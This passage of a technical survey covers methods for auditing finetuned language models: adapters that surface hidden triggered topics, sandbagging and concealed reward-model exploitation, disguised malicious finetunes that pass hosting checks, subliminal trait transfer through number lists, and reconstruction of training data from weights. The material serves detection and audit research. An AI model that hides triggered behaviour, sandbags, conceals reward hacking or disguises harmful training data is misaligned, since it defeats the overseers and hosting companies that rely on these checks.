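3. They train one further LoRA adapter, the DIT adapter. At each step they add it to one of the labelled finetunes, ask the question and adjust only the DIT adapter so that the correct answer becomes more likely.
4. To audit a new finetune of the same base model, they add the finished DIT adapter to it and ask the same question.

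If Mᵢ is the i-th finetune, qᵢ the question, yᵢ the correct answer and A the DIT adapter, training minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁), with p computed by Mᵢ + A

This is the usual loss for a language model, averaged over n finetunes, except that the model changes from one example to the next while the question stays the same. The adapter can't lower the loss much by memorising one answer, so it has to use what each finetune changed.

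Goel and colleagues made 4,760 finetunes, trained the adapter on 4,660 and kept 100 for testing. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives average grades for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two questioning methods did not have the trigger.

| What triggers the hidden topic | Asking the model directly | Asking 20 ordinary questions | DIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code, as in the adapter's training | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
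| An invisible character at the start of the message | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| An invisible character anywhere in the message | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

The adapter had not been trained on any of the 100 topics, and in the last two rows it had not been trained on that kind of trigger either. It also named the topic without the trigger, which ordinary questioning could not do.

The adapter could not identify the trigger. When the researchers trained a version to report the three-digit code, it was right for none of the 100 test models, and the same happened with all five base models they tried. They compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only for one password and stores only a scrambled version (a hash) of that password. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might print "yes", but not which password to type.

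More seriously, the skill did not carry over to other kinds of finetune. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on finetunes that had each learned about one news event, and it described new finetunes of this kind well, with an average grade of 4.22. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the hidden-topic models. Asking the models directly did about as well. An auditor with an undocumented finetune does not know what kind of thing it learned, so could not choose between the two adapters.

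### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with a bigger model and more varied training. Their main experiments use the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model as AuditBench. They made 682 labelled finetunes in eight categories, including odd habits, triggered behaviours, harmful and harmless roles, and simple decision rules. Some finetunes combined one harmful behaviour with harmless distractions.

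They also added a second training stage to reduce invented answers. The adapter described finetunes it had not trained on, and a language model scored each description from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the adapter to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least two points lower, using a standard technique called direct preference optimisation. Of the three changes, they consider the larger model the most important. In the Qwen family, the share of correct descriptions on new finetunes from familiar categories rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion.

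On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of audits with access to the introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals. The adapter's lead over text-based tools may have shrunk since then. Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the training examples for their KTO models had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments, and their best text-based tool now scores 58.0%. The 53% seems to predate the correction, and the 59% probably does too.

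The adapter did better than questioning alone on a model that had learned to exploit 52 supposed flaws in reward models, which developers use to score replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Across 100 questions, 16 of the 52 behaviours were revealed with the adapter and two without it. The adapter's reports never included the behaviours' shared aim, which was to get high scores from reward models, so a reader would have to guess what connected them.

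Shenoy and colleagues also tested disguised malicious finetunes. Some companies let customers finetune a hosted model on their own data after the company has checked it for harmful content. An attacker can disguise harmful examples to pass this check, and the resulting model behaves normally in ordinary use. The researchers made nine such models. They used the introspection adapter and a program that condensed its answers into five predictions. In 57.8% of attempts, they correctly identified that the model would help with harmful requests, and they did so at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter did not describe the disguise. A warning that the safeguards are gone would still be valuable to the hosting company, provided that harmless finetunes don't trigger it too.

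The adapter seems to bring out information that is already easy to access inside the model. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding a single trained vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. This may explain why the method works on finetunes so unlike those it trained on. The adapter can also report behaviours that were already in the base model, though less often. When Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on two base models that each already had an AuditBench behaviour, the adapters reported it 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when a later finetune had introduced it. So even after a correct report, the auditor still has to check whether the base model already had the behaviour.

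Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that these adapters partly memorise the finetunes they train on. With 520 training models, performance on AuditBench peaked after about 300 steps and then declined slightly. To counter this, they create extra training models by averaging the weights of two finetunes and combining their descriptions. On the 14-billion-parameter version of AuditBench, this raised the share of answers that named the hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, to roughly 20%. The gain was less than half a point on document models with KTO, perhaps because these are too different from anything in the training set.

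*LoRAcles* trains a language model to read adapter weights directly, using up to 100,000 example adapters. Its abstract reports the best results so far on AuditBench and some success at describing triggers defined by meaning, such as a subject of conversation, which would go beyond what DIT managed. According to the abstract, the method also often describes behaviours the finetune didn't teach, and it finds only the most prominent changes.

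### False reports on clean models

An introspection adapter also tends to report behaviours it saw in training when a model lacks them, especially in the unmodified base model. Shenoy and colleagues describe its false positive rate as high but give no figure for clean models.

This is unsurprising given how these adapters learn. Every finetune in the training set had some behaviour, so "nothing" was never the right answer. The second training stage teaches the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones, but it doesn't include a model with nothing to describe either.

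An auditor who is looking for problems can reduce false reports by checking them. To check an adapter's report that a model gives dangerous advice about car repairs, the auditor can ask the finetuned model and the base model about brakes and compare the answers. The AuditBench agent uses its tools this way. The check works less well for a behaviour with a secret trigger, because the auditor can't produce the behaviour. A true report of a hidden topic would then look the same as a false one.

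Certification is much harder, because it requires showing that a finetune did *not* teach anything harmful. Suppose a model-sharing site checks 1,000 finetunes, of which ten have a hidden behaviour. A test that catches 90% of the bad models and wrongly flags 20% of the others would flag nine bad models and 198 good ones. The site would have to investigate about 200 models or refuse to certify them. If the test were an adapter that always reports some behaviour, it would flag nearly every model, and the site could certify almost none. Nobody can tell where the introspection adapter falls between these cases without knowing its false positive rate on clean models.

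The closest thing to a measurement comes from two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, meaning to underperform on purpose in tests. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the introspection adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, only about twice the 15.8% from similar AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. The details were usually wrong, because the answers described passwords and subjects from the adapter's own training set. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless finetunes of the 70-billion-parameter model as a control, and they caution that the two sandbagging models may resemble the training examples in some way unrelated to sandbagging.

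Adding harmless models to the training set might help, but it may also make the adapter miss more behaviours. When Shenoy and colleagues included finetunes with harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter reluctant to report harmful behaviour. This trade-off would matter to a certifier, because missed behaviours lead to false certificates.

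The evidence from Boëlle and colleagues does not yet support their suggestion that an adapter of this kind could certify open models. All three of their benchmarks consist of models that had learned something, so they do not measure how often the adapter makes false reports about clean models. On AuditBench, about four in five answers failed to name the behaviour. They also suggest that the adapter's owner might keep it private, which would make it harder for trainers to practise against it, but outsiders would then have to take its error rates on trust.

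Yes-or-no questions about particular behaviours may be easier to answer reliably. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter on both yes-or-no and open questions, and it was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a particular behaviour. A certifier could use this method to check a list of named behaviours, but would first need to know how many of the errors are false alarms and how many are misses. The certificate would not cover any behaviour that nobody had thought to list.

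## A trait passed on through number sequences

Auditors of the cake model could have skipped most of their work if they had seen its training documents, because anyone who reads a few of them can tell what a model would learn from them. Reading the data does not help with subliminal learning, in which a language model with some trait (the teacher) writes training data on an unrelated subject, and a second model (the student) acquires the trait by training on it. The data can consist entirely of lists of numbers.

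Developers often train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation. A developer could therefore pass on a trait without knowing it, and publishing the dataset would not reveal the trait.

### The original experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint and in the journal *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the design on open models:

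1. A system prompt, an instruction that comes before every conversation, tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They finetune the student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on these answers without the cat prompt. They then ask it about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

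Cloud's team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students of a teacher model that preferred owls named owls more than 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%. Computer code and simple maths solutions also transmitted traits. The effect was less consistent in the open model they tried, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which picked up a preference for only four animals.

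Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that Cloud and colleagues also looked for the trait by asking language models to judge the data and by giving them the data as examples in a prompt. Neither approach revealed the trait.

### Why numbers can carry a preference

One explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher is the base model after a small change d to its weights, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

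Δθ = η JᵀJd, and therefore d · Δθ = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the training prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar theorem. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher, because its J then differs from the teacher's.

However, a teacher that only has a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so d is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the cat prompt acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared. When they undid the student's shift along its own learned direction, more than half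 of the trait disappeared.

On this account, the vector makes the model talk about cats and also changes its choice of numbers in arbitrary ways. Filtering removes mentions of cats but leaves the changes in the numbers. Those changes are specific to that model, so training a different model on the numbers usually doesn't make it talk about cats.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the numbers have a meaningful link to the animal. A cat-loving model might write more nines, for instance, because people say cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights that teacher and student share, which should weaken any such link. But the student's change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times in a Llama model.

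Other researchers have tried to locate the signal in the data. Zur and colleagues proposed that some numbers are coupled to some words, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Schrodi and colleagues showed that the effect persists without such coupled tokens. They traced it to a small set of divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. Excluding these tokens from training mostly removes the effect. This result is compatible with Blank and colleagues' account, which describes what the student learns from the numbers that carry the signal.

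### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of training with LoRA adapters. In their Qwen experiments, the effect grew and then shrank as they increased the adapter's rank. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full finetuning. Blank and colleagues also found no effect from full finetuning in three models.

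The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained students on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with a system prompt that said the model was ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students named wolves in 97.9% of answers with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when the prompt said the model was Qwen. An auditor who asked about favourite animals with the wrong system prompt would have missed the preference.

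In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against the claim about LoRA. They used a newer Qwen model that handles both text and images, and trained each student on 100,000 number sequences. When they connected two fully finetuned cat students to an image generator and asked for "My favorite animal", the share of cat pictures rose by 21.4 percentage points. With LoRA students, it rose by 9.9 points. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, without an adapter. This strengthened the effect, even in two Llama models that had barely responded to the usual LoRA training.

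LoRA therefore isn't necessary to pass on a trait, but the training method clearly matters. Amjith and colleagues' full-finetuning result comes from only two students and from pictures rather than text answers. They also used ten times as much data as Nief and colleagues, which may explain part of the disagreement. The signal in each example is weak, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples.

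### Finding the trait in the model

People and language models who read the number lists could not detect the trait, but comparing the base model with the student can reveal it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested 33 models, including a Qwen student that had learned to love cats from numbers. The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between the two models' activations on unrelated web text, and its top ten tokens for this student included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". GPT-5 correctly described the preference without prompting the student.

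That result covers only one model, and other results are less encouraging. Hadley and Gultepe averaged the activation differences over number sequences and decoded them with a simpler technique. This identified the animal when the teacher had been steered with a vector, but mostly failed when the teacher had a system prompt. Amjith and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared their students' average activation shift with the directions of 12,688 English words. Generic words such as "awesome" ranked highest, and the trait was not among the top ten for any of 30 students. When they used students with other traits as a reference, the trait was among the top ten for 26.

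Their more successful method, the weight lens, uses the LoRA update directly. For each word w, they compute a direction τ_w, the difference between the base model's activation for that word and its average activation for the other candidates. The word's score is

s(w) = Σₘ ‖τ_wᵀ ΔWₘ‖²

where ΔWₘ is the update to matrix m, and the sum covers the matrices that write to the activations in nine of the later layers. A high score means that the update can strongly change the activations along that word's direction. The auditor needs the base model and the weight difference, but doesn't have to run the student or see its data.

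Each of the 30 students had learned about one of three animals or three colours. The weight lens ranked the right word first out of 12,688 for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. Most of its wrong first choices were closely related words, such as "kitten" for cat students. When there were only 30 options to rank, the weight lens put the trait first for 25 students, while ranking the options by how much training had raised their probability did so for five.

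Unlike most of the methods in the previous two sections, the weight lens has also been tested on clean models. Amjith and colleagues trained ten students on numbers from a teacher without a trait. At a threshold where it caught 90% of the students with traits, the lens flagged none of these ten. But with so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The test also compares each student with other clean students trained on the same kind of numbers. An auditor who doesn't know what a finetune was trained on would have trouble making suitable clean models.

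The method works less well when the teacher hates something. For students of teachers that hated owls, cats or crimson, the top-ranked words were negative ones such as "coward" and "stressful", and the trait had a median rank of 1,033. When the researchers added phrases such as "hate owl" to a much shorter list of candidates, the correct phrase ranked first for 11 of 19 students. An auditor would have to think to include such phrases.

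Even a perfect reading of the model might not identify the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed the probability of 30 related answers. In 678 of 900 cases, the probability of another answer rose more than that of the teacher's own trait. For example, when the teacher's trait was a preference for emerald, training could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

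### Finding the trait in the data

Hu and colleagues have shown that the data does contain recoverable information about the trait, provided that the auditor also has a suitable model. Their method, SALVE, looks for the system prompt s that makes the number lists least surprising to the base model:

minimise over s: the average of −log p_base(y | x, s)

Here x is a request for numbers and y is the teacher's answer. With unlimited, unfiltered data, the teacher's actual prompt gives the lowest possible loss, because it makes the base model's probabilities identical to the teacher's. But searching through all possible prompts is difficult.

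SALVE first replaces the prompt's words with 128 adjustable vectors and improves them by gradient descent. It then has the model write out its system prompt in ordinary words. Since the first attempt is often generic, SALVE builds the prompt sentence by sentence, generating many candidates and keeping those that best predict the data.

The researchers ran SALVE five times on each of four datasets, whose teachers loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of the 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. A related earlier method did so in 17 runs, and seven other methods did so in none. One of the seven used GPT-5.4-mini to read examples from the data and propose prompts over many rounds, scoring each one. For the cat data, its best prompt described a "strict numeric puzzle solver".

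SALVE also found hidden traits in real data that people might use to train a chatbot. Hu and colleagues took 740,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies and selected 25,000 that subtly encouraged either flattery or malice. For almost all of the five models they tried, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt that clearly reflected the trait. On randomly selected pairs, SALVE almost always returned a generic prompt. This suggests false alarms are uncommon, but the researchers have not measured the false positive rate on a wide range of ordinary datasets. The recovered prompts also contain invented details, such as a warning about being judgmental about carbohydrates in a prompt that reflected flattery.

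An auditor with several datasets from the same teacher can also use the method in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), which finetunes the base model separately on each dataset and looks for a change that all the weight differences share. The estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average weight difference and S is the covariance matrix of the weight differences across datasets. When the changes are uncorrelated, this divides the average strength of each one by its variance. A trait with an average strength of 1 and a variance of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, while a skill with an average strength of 5 and a variance of 4 gets 1.25.

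They tested this on ten kinds of data, including numbers, lists of minerals and news summaries. When they pushed a student far enough along the estimated direction, it began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. But the calculation returns a direction even when there is no trait, and it can't be applied to a single finetune with a single dataset. The experiments also covered only one base model.

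### What the data can't settle

An auditor who has only the finished model can't search the training data for a hidden trait, as a developer with the data can before training. The auditor also can't easily tell whether a preference for cats came from number lists or from stories about cats.

But the data doesn't determine what a particular student learned. SALVE recovered the teacher's trait even from datasets that left the student's behaviour almost unchanged, so a positive result does not mean that a model trained on the data has the trait. The student may also learn something different from what the teacher was told. When Amjith and colleagues asked students of a cat-hating teacher which animal they loved, 39% of the answers named a cat, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. An auditor with both the dataset and the teacher's prompt would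 probably have predicted fewer cat answers, and would still need to test the student.

The data is also much less useful without a record of which model generated it. In the number experiments, Hu and colleagues always ran SALVE on the same model that had generated the lists. If a seller provides the lists but doesn't name that model, an auditor may not know which model to run it on.

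## Rebuilding a training set from the weight difference

The methods so far recover a topic, a behaviour or a favourite animal, but a rights holder or a rival developer may want the training texts themselves. The weight difference includes every training update, so it seems possible to work backwards from it to the examples. Researchers have had some success, though the texts they recover are mostly substitutes for the originals.

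### Influence functions

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. Its best-known tool is the influence function, which estimates how the loss on a particular output would change if the trainer removed one example and trained the model again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

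Here z is a training example and z′ is the query, the output that the investigator wants to explain. L is the loss at the model's final weights, and ∇L(z) and ∇L(z′) are its gradients on the two texts. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on z′, so z helped the model produce it. (The original version has the opposite sign, because it measures the effect of giving z more weight.)

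The Hessian, H, matters because a gradient of the same size moves the weights further where the loss is flatter. Suppose a model has two weights and the loss curves four times as sharply along the first, so H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. If the query's gradient is (1, 1), a training example with gradient (1, 0) scores 1/4 and one with gradient (0, 1) scores 1. Both would score 1 without H.

Influence functions can rank candidate texts that somebody has already supplied, but they can't discover unknown training data, because computing ∇L(z) requires the text of z. H is an average over the training set, so an auditor without the data has to approximate it. The auditor can still score a public text this way, but the score only estimates how training on that text would affect the output, so a text that the trainer never used can score highly.

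The ranking is approximate even with the full training set. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before then. It estimates the effect of removing one example at a time, so if fifty documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method uses a simpler approximation.

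Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores rank the right training examples highest. They trained some small GPT-2-type models on a full corpus and others on the same corpus after removing every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. Only the models trained on the full corpus learned the property. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but did not always contain the property.

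### Attribution on finetunes

That experiment used models trained from scratch. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested attribution on LoRA finetunes of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The finetunes learned invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, that the base model could not have known. For a fact stated in N documents, they measured the share of those documents ranked in the top N.

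The standard methods did badly when several documents stated the same fact. As the number of these documents rose from 1 to 50, the share of them found by TRAK, a widely used method, fell from about 90% to below 10%. The share found by EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 70% to 45%. TRAK found almost nothing when irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions were added. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, because the questions and the right documents shared unusual words.

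Yu and colleagues traced the failures to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the standard score averages over all of them. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct token probability p, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p/(1 − p)))

The right-hand side contains the gradient of a different loss, the negative log-odds. For a token the finetuned model has learned to predict with p = 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is only a hundredth as large. Under the usual loss, the tokens that state the learned fact can therefore have very little effect on the document's score.

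The researchers switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant lookalikes, the simplest gradient method found 1% of the right documents without either change. It found 35% with only the new loss, 30% with only the top-ten-token average, and all of them with both. Across six methods, making both changes raised the average share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

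The new loss also helped on an existing fact-tracing benchmark, where the researchers deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Factual accuracy dropped by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the new loss, which is good evidence that the new ranking found documents that mattered. However, all of these tests used single-token answers, and an investigator would have to choose how many tokens to keep without knowing the right answer.

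*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim, even after other methods have given negative results. A trainer and an auditor could prevent this by agreeing on the method before anyone computes a score.

### Searching public text with SELECT

When no candidate training texts are available, Morris and colleagues draw candidates from public text. Their method, SELECT, searches for a small set of texts such that training on them would move the base model's weights towards the finetuned model's. It requires both sets of weights and assumes that the investigator knows the optimiser and the number of training steps used in the finetune.

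1. *Label the candidates.* If the finetune sorts news articles into four topics, the investigator runs it on each public passage and takes its answer as the label. A Wikipedia passage about a bank might get the label "business". For models that simply continue text, the passage supplies its own next tokens.
2. *Create intermediate checkpoints.* An example's gradient changes during training, but the investigator has only the start and the end. SELECT therefore mixes the two models in different proportions: θ̂ⱼ = (j/P)θ₀ + (1 − j/P)θ_f, for j from 1 to P.
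3. *Compute and compress the gradients.* To save time, SELECT uses only the gradient of the last layer. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it to 4,096 numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between vectors.
4. *Choose texts one at a time*, so that their combined effect points along the weight difference.

The vector from each checkpoint to the finetuned model is θ_f − θ̂ⱼ = (j/P)(θ_f − θ₀), so the target direction is the same at every checkpoint and only the candidates' gradients vary.

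The sign needs care. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the vector to compare with the weight difference is an example's update, u(x) = −∇ℓ(x), where ℓ(x) is the loss on text x. Morris and colleagues print the objective with ∇ℓ and no minus sign. Read literally, it would select texts that push the model away from the finetune. With the sign corrected and d = θ_f − θ₀, the objective at the base model is to find the set of texts B that maximises

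Σ u(x) · d, summed over all x in B

A second problem with this objective is that it is a plain sum, so each text's contribution doesn't depend on the others in the set, and the best set of 1,000 texts is the 1,000 with the highest individual scores. The printed algorithm adds each chosen gradient to every candidate, which is meant to account for earlier choices, but this changes all the candidates' scores by the same amount and so doesn't change their order.

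The experiments show that SELECT and individual ranking give very different results, so the researchers' program must do something more than the printed steps. The likeliest explanation is that it normalises the running total. If S is the sum of the updates chosen so far, the next choice would then be the text x that maximises the cosine similarity

cos(S + u(x), d) = (S + u(x)) · d / (‖S + u(x)‖ ‖d‖)

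Suppose that there are only two weights, the weight difference is (3, 1), and the investigator wants two of three candidates.

| Candidate update | Dot product with (3, 1) | Cosine on its own | Cosine after adding it to (2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6.0 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| (2, 0.1) | 6.1 | 0.963 | already chosen |
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.316 | 0.984 |

Ranking the candidates individually selects (2, 0.1) and (2, 0), which are nearly the same. Choosing by the cosine between the running sum and the target also starts with (2, 0.1), but then takes (0, 1), because it supplies the part of the target still missing. In a real search, the near-duplicates might be two passages about the same football club. *Influential Language Data Selection* (2024), which is about choosing training data for a known task, also describes how selecting by gradient similarity leads to duplicates.

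### An equivalent dataset

To test SELECT, Morris and colleagues finetuned models on 10,000 examples, used the method to choose 1,000 texts from a different source, and trained a new model on those texts. The classification experiments used GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, with AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, and Wikipedia passages as the candidate texts.

The text-continuation experiments used Llama models and two general collections of web and Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. The last two columns of the table give the distance between the chosen texts and the true training data. To calculate this distance, the researchers converted each text to a vector that represents its meaning, then measured how far, on average,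 one collection's vectors would have to move to match the other's.

| Training data for the new model | Accuracy, AG News | Perplexity, 3-billion-parameter Llama | Distance, AG News | Distance, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 65.6% | 3.31 | 1.11 | 1.331 |
| Highest individual scores | 48.0% | 9.93 | 1.11 | 1.329 |
| SELECT | 80.1% | 2.30 | 1.07 | 1.329 |
| The true data | 88.3% | 2.01 | – | – |

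SELECT recovered much of the finetune's performance, but the texts it chose were barely closer to the true data than random ones. In a separate check, the researchers replaced all the chosen texts with true ones, and the distance fell to 0.685. They attribute the flat Llama figures to the two collections being very similar to begin with. For AG News, at least, SELECT produced a different dataset that trains nearly the same skill.

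Some of that skill comes from the labels. Random passages labelled by the finetuned model already gave 65.6% accuracy, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. Using the weight difference to choose the texts added about 14 points. It also helped on two other classification tasks, but the new models remained well short of the originals. Accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on a task with 14 categories, where the true data gave 88%, and from 55% to 64% on film reviews, where the true data gave 81%.

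The choice of candidates also matters. Wikipedia passages gave 79.2% on AG News, close to the 81.8% from candidates drawn from AG News itself, but film reviews gave only 36.3%. An investigator who doesn't know what the finetune is for could easily search the wrong collection. Knowing the trainer's optimiser mattered less. Across nine combinations of optimisers, SELECT's perplexity with a 1-billion-parameter Llama stayed between 1.97 and 2.73, compared with at least 3.39 for random texts.

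An equivalent dataset may be enough for a developer who wants to imitate a finetune. The dataset is much less useful to an author who suspects that the trainer used a particular book, because a high-ranking passage may only resemble what the trainer used. SELECT also can only return texts that are among the candidates. For the model that learned false facts about baking, a search of Wikipedia might well return passages about cakes, but they probably wouldn't include advice to put a hot cake in the freezer.

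Morris and colleagues also mixed the true training data into the candidates. As its share rose from 10% to about 90%, the chosen texts became more similar to the true data and the new model's accuracy improved. They suggest that SELECT could locate leaked training data. The trend alone doesn't establish this, since random selection would also pick more true examples as their share grew. Deciding whether a trainer used one specific text requires a membership test with a measured false positive rate.

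### Estimating the proportions of a mixture

An investigator who can't recover the texts may still be able to estimate how much of each kind the trainer used. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, do this with many of the same ingredients as SELECT. They mix the base and finetuned weights to make 15 intermediate checkpoints. At each one they take sample texts from every category and compute

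m = −∇ℓ(x) · v / ‖v‖

where v is the difference between the finetuned model and the checkpoint. The minus sign is explicit this time, so a high score means that training on x would move the checkpoint towards the finetune. Averaging the scores in each category gives a table with one row per category and one column per checkpoint. A small neural network then converts the table into estimated proportions.

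Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 small, two early language models with a little over 100 million parameters each. They used four text collections with between 3 and 10 categories. For each collection and model, they made 40 finetunes on 5,000 examples each, varying the mix of categories. WARP's estimates of each category's proportion were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Always guessing equal proportions gave an error of 15.4 points. A simpler method, based on how much the finetune had reduced the loss on each sample, gave errors of 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2.

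An error of 10 points is large when there are only a few categories. On AG News, the GPT-2 estimates were off by 11.5 points per category, so a true share of 25% could come out as 14% or 36%. With ten categories, the error was 6.4 points, barely better than the 6.9-point error from guessing equal shares. Oddly, the artificial checkpoints worked better than real ones saved during training. Huang and colleagues think this is because a real training path is noisy.

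WARP also needs a lot of prior knowledge. The samples must come from the same source as the finetuning data, and their categories must be known. To train the neural network, an investigator would also have to make other finetunes with known proportions. WARP used 32. A version without this network had an error of 8.6 points for BERT and 12.7 for GPT-2. With or without the network, the estimated shares add up to 100%, so a category the investigator left out can't appear in the answer.

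In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to estimate the mixture directly from another model's weights. One difficulty is that different weights can produce identical behaviour. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weight matrices but not the model's output. They represent each model as a graph so that these swaps make no difference. This reduced the error in the estimated mixture by 25% compared with earlier networks of this kind, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They describe their tasks, which also include detecting whether a model has been finetuned, as small-scale stand-ins for real audits.

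### Recognising the subject of an adapter

A still coarser question is what general field a finetune's data came from. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 LoRA adapters for a small Qwen model on 18 public datasets covering medicine, computer code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. Rane then tested whether a simple classifier could identify each adapter's field after learning only from adapters trained on other datasets.

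| What the classifier used | Correct field | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Size and spread of the weight changes | 42% | 19–64% |
| Activations on 200 neutral prompts | 61% | 42–81% |
| Replies to the same prompts | 64% | 42–86% |

The intervals account for two adapters trained on the same dataset not being independent evidence. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the interval for the weights includes 20%, so the experiment doesn't establish that these weight measurements reveal the field at all.

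Rane had expected the weights to be the most informative, but the classifier was given only the size and distribution of the weight changes, not their directions. Amjith and colleagues showed that the directions can be very informative by using them to identify a student's favourite animal. The size measurements also changed with the adapter's rank. When Rane tested five adapters with a rank of 64 instead of 16, the classifier labelled all five as medical, although only one was.

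The replies were equally informative without token probabilities, so an ordinary customer of a hosted model could collect the same evidence. The prompts avoided all five subjects, with requests such as "Describe your morning routine." When classifying the replies, the classifier most often confused code and mathematics. It can only output one of the five subjects, so it would also assign one of them to an adapter trained on something else, such as legal contracts.

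The classifier recognised a familiar dataset much more easily than a field. After seeing one adapter trained on a dataset, it matched another to the same dataset every time from the weights and 94% of the time from the replies. This still worked almost perfectly when Rane trained a further adapter on a fresh sample from each dataset. An investigator could therefore train adapters on a few suspected public datasets and check which one the unknown adapter most resembles. The experiment doesn't show how well this would work if the trainer had used another base model or different training settings, or if the right dataset wasn't among those suspected.

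### Language models that read raw weights

In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT printed the weights of small neural networks as text and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what the networks were for. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly named the games that four networks had learned to play and the languages of three small text models. If this worked for large finetunes, an auditor could ask what data a model had trained on.

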